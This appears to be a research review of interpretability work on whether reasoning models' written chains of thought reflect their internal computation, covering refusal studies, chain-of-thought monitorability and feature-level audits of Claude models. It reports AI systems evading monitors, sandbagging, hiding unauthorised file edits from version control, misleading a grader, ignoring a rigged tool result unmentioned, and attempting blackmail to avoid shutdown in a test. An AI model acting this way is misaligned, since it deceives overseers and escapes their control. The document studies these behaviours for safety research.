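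Inserting a few of each feature's most activating words into text without reasoning made 45 to 90 per cent of the top 100 features more active, counting small effects. In the main experiments, 23 to 66 per cent responded strongly, so typical words explain many of these features well but others only partly.

For features that didn't respond to single words, the researchers asked another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples. It wrote passages that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and reworded real reasoning to make the feature inactive. It had up to ten rounds to find three examples of each kind. None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases that open an explanation, such as "Let's break down", or to the formal style of a textbook.

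This test may be too strict. A capable model with ten attempts might find exceptions even for features that nobody disputes, such as one for a particular city. Testing a few of those features the same way would show how often the procedure rejects valid ones. The result also applies only to single features. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many features, or mixed with typical words in the same feature.

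Their steering experiment adds little evidence. Strengthening each of three top features in Gemma 3 12B left its score on a mathematics competition unchanged or lower, and reduced its score on a set of difficult science questions from 38 per cent to between 14 and 33 per cent. The abstract calls the changes minimal, which doesn't fit the larger drops. But strengthening unrelated features can also lower scores, as it did in Phi-3 Mini, so the drops don't show that these features are involved in reasoning.

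*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from R1. Suppressing the most active features consistently disrupted the mathematical formatting and the box around the final answer. When the model was reasoning at length, suppression also made its continuations longer, with more remarks about its own thinking but less information. The paper concludes that reasoning and output structure are tightly coupled. The most active features may instead mainly control the form of the text, as Ma and colleagues would predict.

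If so, a monitor that relied on reasoning features could mistake the style of careful thought for careful thought itself. The arithmetic graphs for Haiku are less prone to this problem because they depended on features for specific numbers and operations. CRV and CIE-Scorer don't use feature labels, but they could still learn from typical wording. Researchers could test for this by rewording a chain of thought without changing its meaning and checking whether the score stays the same. A stronger test would use replies in which a hint demonstrably changed the answer, since the labels would then depend on what influenced the model rather than on how its reasoning is worded.

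## Refusal in models that reason before answering

Haiku's refusal has to be determined before it writes the first word of its reply. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought first, and its refusal could be determined at any point in that chain. If so, the written reasoning may help cause the refusal as well as describe it.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (*Beyond a Single Direction*, 2026) tested this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger reasoning model R1. They took 100 harmful requests that the model refuses, steered it away from refusal along a single refusal direction, and varied what happened to the chain of thought.

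### Keeping, removing and rewriting the reasoning

| Steering | Chain of thought | Requests the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| No | Rewritten under steering, then reused | 48% |

With the original reasoning kept fixed, steering can change only how the model processes that text and what it answers. This condition measures how far steering can overturn a refusal when the preceding reasoning still supports refusing. When the reasoning was removed, the share of answered requests rose from 39 to 70 per cent. Yang and colleagues conclude that the original reasoning reinforces the refusal by partly rebuilding the signal that steering weakens.

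Nearly all the refusals disappeared when the model wrote new reasoning under steering, but steering could affect both the reasoning and the answer. To separate the two effects, the researchers gave the new reasoning to the unsteered model. It answered 48 per cent of the requests, so the reasoning alone had about half the effect of reasoning and steering together.

These are causal tests, because the researchers changed the steering or the reasoning and measured the outcome. However, the researchers don't report how often the model complies without steering or reasoning. Suppose it answered 40 of the 100 requests then. The reasoning would still support refusal, since the unsteered model refuses all 100 with it. But steering would increase compliance by only 30 points without the reasoning, compared with 39 points with it, so the results wouldn't show that reasoning reduces the effect of steering.

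The choice of requests also matters. Yang and colleagues kept only requests that the model refuses after reasoning, so any disruption could only increase compliance, and answering without reasoning is unusual for a model trained to reason. By contrast, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* that cutting the reasoning short made poorly aligned reasoning models, a group that seems to include this one, refuse more often. The two results are compatible because Yin and colleagues also included many requests that their models answer. Reasoning can therefore support refusal on some requests and undermine it on others.

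### Influence without a full explanation

A model that ignored its chain of thought would have kept refusing when given the reused reasoning. This rules out the kind of unfaithfulness in which the reasoning has no effect on the answer, but it doesn't show that the reasoning states every cause of the answer.

The same experiment suggests that the written reasoning doesn't fully determine whether the model refuses. In 39 cases, steering changed whether the model refused or answered without changing a word of the reasoning, so something outside the text must have affected the outcome. Likewise, the unsteered model still refused about half the requests after reading reasoning that had mostly led to compliance under steering.

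Steering is an artificial cause that the model never had a chance to learn to report, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary refusals have causes missing from the reasoning. Yang and colleagues noticed that the original reasoning stressed ethical objections and the steered reasoning omitted them, but they didn't check whether this held across all the samples or delete the objections to see whether the model would then comply. They say they haven't established whether the reasoning is faithful.

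### How early the outcome is settled

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested how much a model's chain of thought influences whether it refuses, without using steering. They had four open reasoning models write five chains of thought for each prompt and five replies after each chain. If the chain determines whether the model refuses, replies that follow the same chain should all refuse or all comply, even when replies to the prompt as a whole are mixed. In all four models, refusal varied much less among replies that followed the same chain than among all replies to the prompt.

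Yamaguchi and colleagues then chose prompts for which different chains of reasoning led to different outcomes, and had two of the models continue from longer and longer portions of that reasoning. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For one request, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98 over 15 replies each. The same openings had broadly similar effects in a second model trained on R1's output. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was determined more gradually. The researchers suggest that training a model to imitate another's reasoning may teach it what deliberation looks like without teaching it to use deliberation fully, though the models also differ in size.

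Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, are more sceptical about the role of reasoning. In four open models, including GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe on the activations at the first reasoning token predicted whether the final reply would be a refusal, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. The token itself predicted almost nothing, so the probe was relying on other information in the activations.

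They also stopped the reasoning part of the way through and generated several replies from that point. If a share *q* of these were refusals, they measured the remaining uncertainty as

$$V = 4q(1-q)$$

which is 1 when refusal and compliance are equally likely and 0 when the outcome is certain. A refusal rate of 95 per cent gives 0.19. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2 in every model. Ri and colleagues conclude that the rest of the reasoning mostly continues on a course set early and serves largely to rationalise it.

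The reasoning may still matter, because its first fifth may determine whether the model refuses. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for 3 to 30 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt, so for most prompts the request alone may be enough to determine the outcome. The findings of Yamaguchi and colleagues are consistent with this, since their sentence-by-sentence test used only prompts on which the reasoning made a difference.

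The visible deliberation is a poor guide to which prompts those are. Ri and colleagues looked for places where the text switched between favouring refusal and favouring compliance, and found that between 71 and 92 per cent of these switches had no measurable effect on the reply. The switches that did have an effect nearly always moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested.

Adding safety reminders to the reasoning didn't make the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, one such method cut compliance with harmful requests from 71 to 31 per cent but raised refusals of harmless ones from 21 to 49 per cent.

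### When the reply departs from the reasoning

Yin and colleagues found that some models identify a request as harmful throughout their reasoning and then comply. They trained a linear probe to predict refusal and applied it to every token of the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal rose, stayed high and then dropped sharply at the template tokens that close the reasoning. Better aligned models showed little or no drop.

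A small group of attention heads contributed to the drop. Disabling about 3 per cent of the heads brought the success rate of attacks below 10 per cent. This is causal evidence that these heads help suppress refusal. It also indicates that part of the decision is made after the reasoning has ended, so someone who read only the chain of thought would miss that part.

The reverse also happens. In *CoT is Not the Chain of Truth* (February 2026), Tong, Gong and colleagues asked three reasoning models, which they call Llama-8B, Qwen-4B and Qwen-8B, to write fake news. In some cases the model refused, but only after its reasoning had produced usable material, such as an angle for the story. The researchers labelled these cases "potential unsafe". They used "unsafe" for cases where the model went along with the request, and "safe" for cases where both the reasoning and the reply were harmless.

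The unsafe and potentially unsafe cases together made up about 80 per cent of all cases. The paper's introduction presents this as the share of refusals that followed unsafe reasoning, but the figure also includes cases where the model complied, so the share among refusals can't be calculated from it alone. If 80 of 100 cases fall into the two categories and the model complied in 60 of them, then 20 of its 40 refusals followed unsafe reasoning, or 50 per cent. If it complied in only 20 of them, the share would be 60 of 80, or 75 per cent.

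Tong and colleagues compared the models' activations layer by layer to find where safe and unsafe reasoning diverge. The largest differences fell within runs of three layers. According to the paper, most of these runs are in the middle of the network, but its table lists some about a quarter of the way through Llama-8B and others near the end of Qwen-4B.

Within those layers, they measured how each attention head responds to small changes in its scores. If *p* is the list of attention weights that a head gives to different positions, its sensitivity is the matrix

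$$J = \text{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}$$

From this they derived three measures. "Stability" is the largest effect a small change can have, so a lower value means a more stable head. For a head that attends to only two positions, equal weights give a maximum effect of 0.5, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18. "Geometry" is how much the most sensitive direction varies between prompts, and "energy" is how much of the response is concentrated in a few directions. In safe reasoning, the most relevant heads were more stable, their most sensitive directions varied less between prompts, and their responses were more concentrated.

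All three measures depend only on the attention weights, so they show how a head spreads its attention but not what information it copies. They therefore can't identify the idea that led the model to plan a fake story or to refuse.

The researchers also disturbed these heads, which lowered safety scores more than disturbing random heads did. But the scores came from a classifier applied to the model's final-layer activations, so the test shows only that the heads affect those activations. It does not show that the model would write more harmful reasoning or refuse less often.

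Unsafe reasoning before a refusal may still be faithful, because a model may really consider a plan and then drop it. To judge faithfulness, researchers would need to know why the model dropped the plan and whether that reason appears in the text. Either way, the reasoning is a safety problem because anyone who can read it can use what it contains.

### Why feature-level studies are rare

Yang et al. and Yamaguchi et al. steered along single directions, Ri et al. used linear probes, Yin et al. used a probe and attention heads, and Tong et al. relied mainly on attention heads. None of these results comes from feature-level tools, and there seem to be few, if any, SAE or transcoder studies that trace a refusal through a model's written reasoning.

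The closest work covers only part of the problem. He et al. steered Qwen3 models towards refusal, but found the features using a scripted refusal without reasoning. In *REINS*, Ding, Xu et al. (2026) suppressed SAE features that supported a harmful answer and strengthened others that supported refusal, but tested this on base models. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* compares SAE features with and without reasoning, but doesn't study refusal. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents SAEs for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, lists the study of features across different lines of reasoning as future work.

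Attribution graphs are hard to apply here because each explains a single token, while the decision may be spread over thousands. A graph for the first word of a refusal might lead back to a sentence in the reasoning about why the request is unacceptable. Explaining why the model wrote that sentence requires another graph, and so on towards the prompt. Losses compound with each step. If each graph traced 80 per cent of the influence to features, a chain of five would trace only 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Earlier reasoning also affects later tokens through attention patterns, which standard graphs hold fixed.

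Choosing a starting point is also harder. Haiku's standard apology made "I" an obvious token to trace, but the refusals of reasoning models are less uniform. In a small check by Yang and colleagues, a search for stock phrases found only 36 per cent of the refusals that people had identified. The same prompt can produce different reasoning each time, so a graph of one chain may not explain another.

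Two detectors, CRV from Zhao and colleagues and CIE-Scorer from Shen and colleagues, trace long reasoning in smaller parts. *GraphGhost* (2025) combines dependencies between tokens along a whole chain, on the grounds that reasoning doesn't arise from isolated tokens. These methods make long reasoning more manageable, but researchers haven't yet used them to explain a refusal.

It would be more practical to find the decisive sentence by resampling and build graphs only for that sentence. The two openings that led DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to opposite outcomes would make a good first case, because each is only a sentence long and they mean nearly the same thing. Researchers could look for features that differ between them, swap those features and see whether the outcome changes.

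## Checking the stated reasoning of newer Claude models

Anthropic has applied feature-level tools to its recent models, mainly in audits before release. It publishes some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In several cases, the researchers compared a model's internal activity with what the model had written.

These comparisons matter more if the chain of thought is becoming less informative, and OpenAI has found signs of this in its newest model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reports that "GPT‑6 Astra's monitorability has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", an earlier model. Astra's system card, quoted in *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, defines monitorability as how much incriminating information the chain of thought contains when a model misbehaves. OpenAI found that Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include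 such information. When pushed to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without detection and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* reports that the system card calls the decrease "substantial". However, OpenAI's evidence that Astra could evade its monitors comes largely from tests in which the company told the model to do so. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in innocent-looking text, and found that it breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

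Monitorability isn't quite the same as faithfulness. A short chain of thought could contain nothing false but leave out the step a monitor would need to see, so OpenAI's finding doesn't show that Astra misdescribes its computation more often. The finding still gives developers a reason to examine models' internals as well as their text, and OpenAI concludes that auditing needs techniques beyond the chain of thought.

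A related concern is Astra's architecture, which reportedly uses looped transformers. These run the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more computation before writing each token. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

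### Features in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes experiments with SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published two months later, devotes a longer part of the alignment assessment to the model's internals, including activity during destructive actions, cover-ups and tests.

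The third-party summary *White-Box Interpretability* reports that Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through Mythos Preview and used gradients to estimate which features affected the model's behaviour. The features had labels such as "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Another summary, *Section 4b*, describes an automated system that sampled transcripts during training and checked them for features related to deception, distress and awareness of being tested.

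These features were also active when early versions of Mythos Preview covered up rule violations. In one case, described in the newsletter kenhuangus, the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to change, then altered the version-control system to keep the edits out of its history. Features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during the relevant reasoning. Anthropic detected such cover-ups in less than 0.001 per cent of interactions.

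The features suggest that the model represented its action as concealment, which makes an innocent mistake less likely. But without intervening on the features, we can't tell whether they caused the cover-up or were active only because the model was writing code that conceals something.

Anthropic makes a similar claim about the later Mythos 5, which sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. The company's interpretability analyses indicate that the model represents these actions as transgressive while it carries them out. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 often recognises tests or reasons about how it will be graded, and doesn't always write this down.

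### A tool result that Opus 4.6 ignored

During the audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

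The researchers first examined the case with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences. The descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then went back to that answer. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive the user.

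An attribution graph built from SAE features supported the first part of this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Opus 4.6 read the problem, before it used the tool. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output, but the earlier answer had more influence on the reply. This is almost the reverse of the calculator case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the model claimed to have used a tool it didn't have.

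The researchers report no intervention for this case. They could have suppressed the features for 91 to see whether Opus 4.6 would then report 492. The graph shows where the number came from but not why the model failed to mention the conflict. The system prompt may have played a part, because it stated that users couldn't see tool outputs, though it also required accurate reports.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

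Where an SAE gives a list of features, an NLA gives a passage of text, so nobody has to label the features first. One language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector *h* and writes a description *z*. A second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training minimises the error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2, \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h)$$

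where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. Both start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that *h* comes from. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that allow a better reconstruction. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2}$$

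Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If predicting the average for every activation gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs in the study reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. The verbaliser and reconstructor could in principle develop a private code, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

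A more serious concern is that, before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the verbaliser on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. A description may sound like a report of a model's thoughts partly because of this training.

### Testing the descriptions

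Researchers can test a description by editing it. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the description to refer to a mouse, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. This worked only about half the time. When it did, the model usually rhymed with "mouse" or "house".

A second experiment is more convincing because the edit did not contain the expected output. The experiment followed up on a case in Mythos Preview's training in which the model had to complete a task without using macros. The model used one anyway and added a variable to its code indicating that it hadn't. NLA descriptions suggested that the model meant the variable to mislead a grader, although it wrote nothing about a grader.

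To study this kind of behaviour, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. The description therefore seems to have captured information about the reward that affected the choice. But the test used a different model and a much simpler task, so it doesn't confirm the description of Mythos Preview's motive.

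NLAs also did better than SAEs in a test with a known answer. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score replies during training, and to hide this from users. AI agents with an NLA could identify the hidden objective without seeing the training data. SAEs did not reliably help. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the objective that connected them.

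The verbaliser started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so it had already learned about the supposed biases. It might have mentioned them partly from that knowledge, even if the activation contained little about them. Those mentions would still help an auditor find the objective, but they would be weaker evidence of what the model represented at that moment.

NLA descriptions make false claims about the text the model has read at a substantial rate, which didn't fall during training. For example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records included a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims were more reliable when they concerned broad themes rather than details, or when they recurred over several tokens. But the researchers could measure this only for claims about the text, which anyone can check, so nobody knows how often the descriptions include made-up motives or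 beliefs.

### Unspoken recognition of tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. To see how often this recognition occurs without appearing in the text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's replies. They counted a reply as test-aware if the NLA's description of at least one token referred to an evaluation.

By this measure, more than 5 per cent of replies showed awareness of being tested in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

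Checking 50 tokens per reply makes false alarms more likely. If one description in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, and these mistakes were independent, the method would flag about 5 per cent of replies produced without any suspicion of a test. The results just above 5 per cent are therefore weak evidence on their own.

The researchers also tried to make the model more or less likely to suspect a test. Steering it towards recognising a test raised the NLA's measure in all six evaluations they tried, and steering it away lowered the measure. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations, although some differences were within noise. The measure therefore seems to track something real, but it doesn't show how strongly the model suspects a test.

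The NLA can also miss what the model openly writes. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the NLA detected less awareness of the test than the written reasoning showed, because few of the sampled tokens came from the passage where the model mentioned the test. Any percentage for test awareness depends on the detector. According to the wiki page *Claude Mythos Preview*, Anthropic reported that in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, the model privately considered the possibility of a test.

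### The J-space

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, take a different approach. They look for directions that tend to make a model say a particular word, now or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ affects the final layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

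The first formula averages, over 1,000 prompts, the effect of a change at position *t* on that position and all later ones, *t′*. Averaging matters because a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever it is doing in that context. The second formula uses the model's output matrix, $W_U$, to turn an activation into a ranked list of words.

Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction. The J-space is the set of activations formed by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. Unlike SAE features, the directions come with labels and don't require training a dictionary. But they account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations, and most SAE features lie largely outside the J-space.

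To test whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues swapped them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and "spider" appears in the J-lens although it isn't in the prompt. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer became 6. Across 50 similar questions, swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5.

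The researchers also compared the J-space with the rest of the activations. They found directions for intermediate concepts without using the J-lens, then split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the outside part, which was much larger, changed it in 28 per cent, and in 6 per cent when they held the relevant J-space directions fixed. This is good evidence that the J-space carries much of the model's unspoken reasoning on such questions.

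Removing the most active J-space directions harmed Sonnet 4.5's answers to school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space. If so, the chain of thought is part of the calculation, though individual sentences in it could still be misleading.

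The J-lens lists words instead of writing sentences, so it can't invent a quotation or an event, but it can still mislead. Some of its lists make no sense to the researchers, and it handles only concepts that fit in a single token. It also doesn't show how the words relate to each other. In the rigged calculation, for example, "hiding" appeared in Opus 4.6 before the tool had returned anything, and "secret" appeared just afterwards. These words might refer to a plan to deceive, or equally to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

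A missing word is also weak evidence that a model isn't considering something. For instance, the model can continue a text in Spanish without relying on the J-space direction for "Spanish". Gurnee and colleagues warn that misaligned behaviour might also bypass the J-space if a model has practised it enough.

### Removing signs of a test from Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues used the J-space to examine a blackmail test in which Sonnet 4.5 reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. The J-lens listed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, and later listed words such as "leverage" and "threat" before the model began its reply.

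The researchers then removed the directions for words related to artificial scenarios and ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each:

| | Unchanged model | Test-related directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes that it is in a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The first result follows partly from the method, since the researchers removed directions that make the model say words such as "fake". The blackmail attempts are more informative because they suggest that recognising the test had helped prevent blackmail. If so, Sonnet 4.5 was describing a real influence on its behaviour when it wrote that the situation was a test, though that doesn't make its reasoning a complete account. In most altered runs, the model still refused and argued that blackmail was wrong.

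The main comparison is with an unchanged model. Removing the same number of unrelated directions would help show whether the blackmail attempts came from the model no longer recognising the test or from general disruption. The six prompts are also versions of one scenario, so the 7 per cent rate is weak evidence of how Sonnet 4.5 would behave elsewhere.

### What outsiders can repeat

Anthropic trained these models, built most of the tools and chose which episodes to publish. The cases show that its methods can sometimes reveal things missing from a model's text. They don't show how often the methods fail or how many unclear cases the researchers left out. Outsiders can't repeat the internal analyses because they don't have the models' weights or activations. Most can't even run the same prompts on Mythos Preview, because Anthropic gave access only to selected partners.

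Researchers outside Anthropic can test the methods on open models, as they can with Gemma Scope 2. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and several trained NLAs, and J-lens results for open models are available on Neuronpedia. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small J-lens example on an open model. Anthropic also invited outside experts to comment on the J-space paper, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists behind the theory of the brain that inspired it. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents these as independent perspectives, though commentary alone does not show that the results replicate.

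Even behaviour that can be observed without access to activations can be hard to reproduce. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the odd-number experiment on Opus 4.6 is sensitive to small changes in the prompt and sampling settings, and doesn't seem to work on Anthropic's public API.
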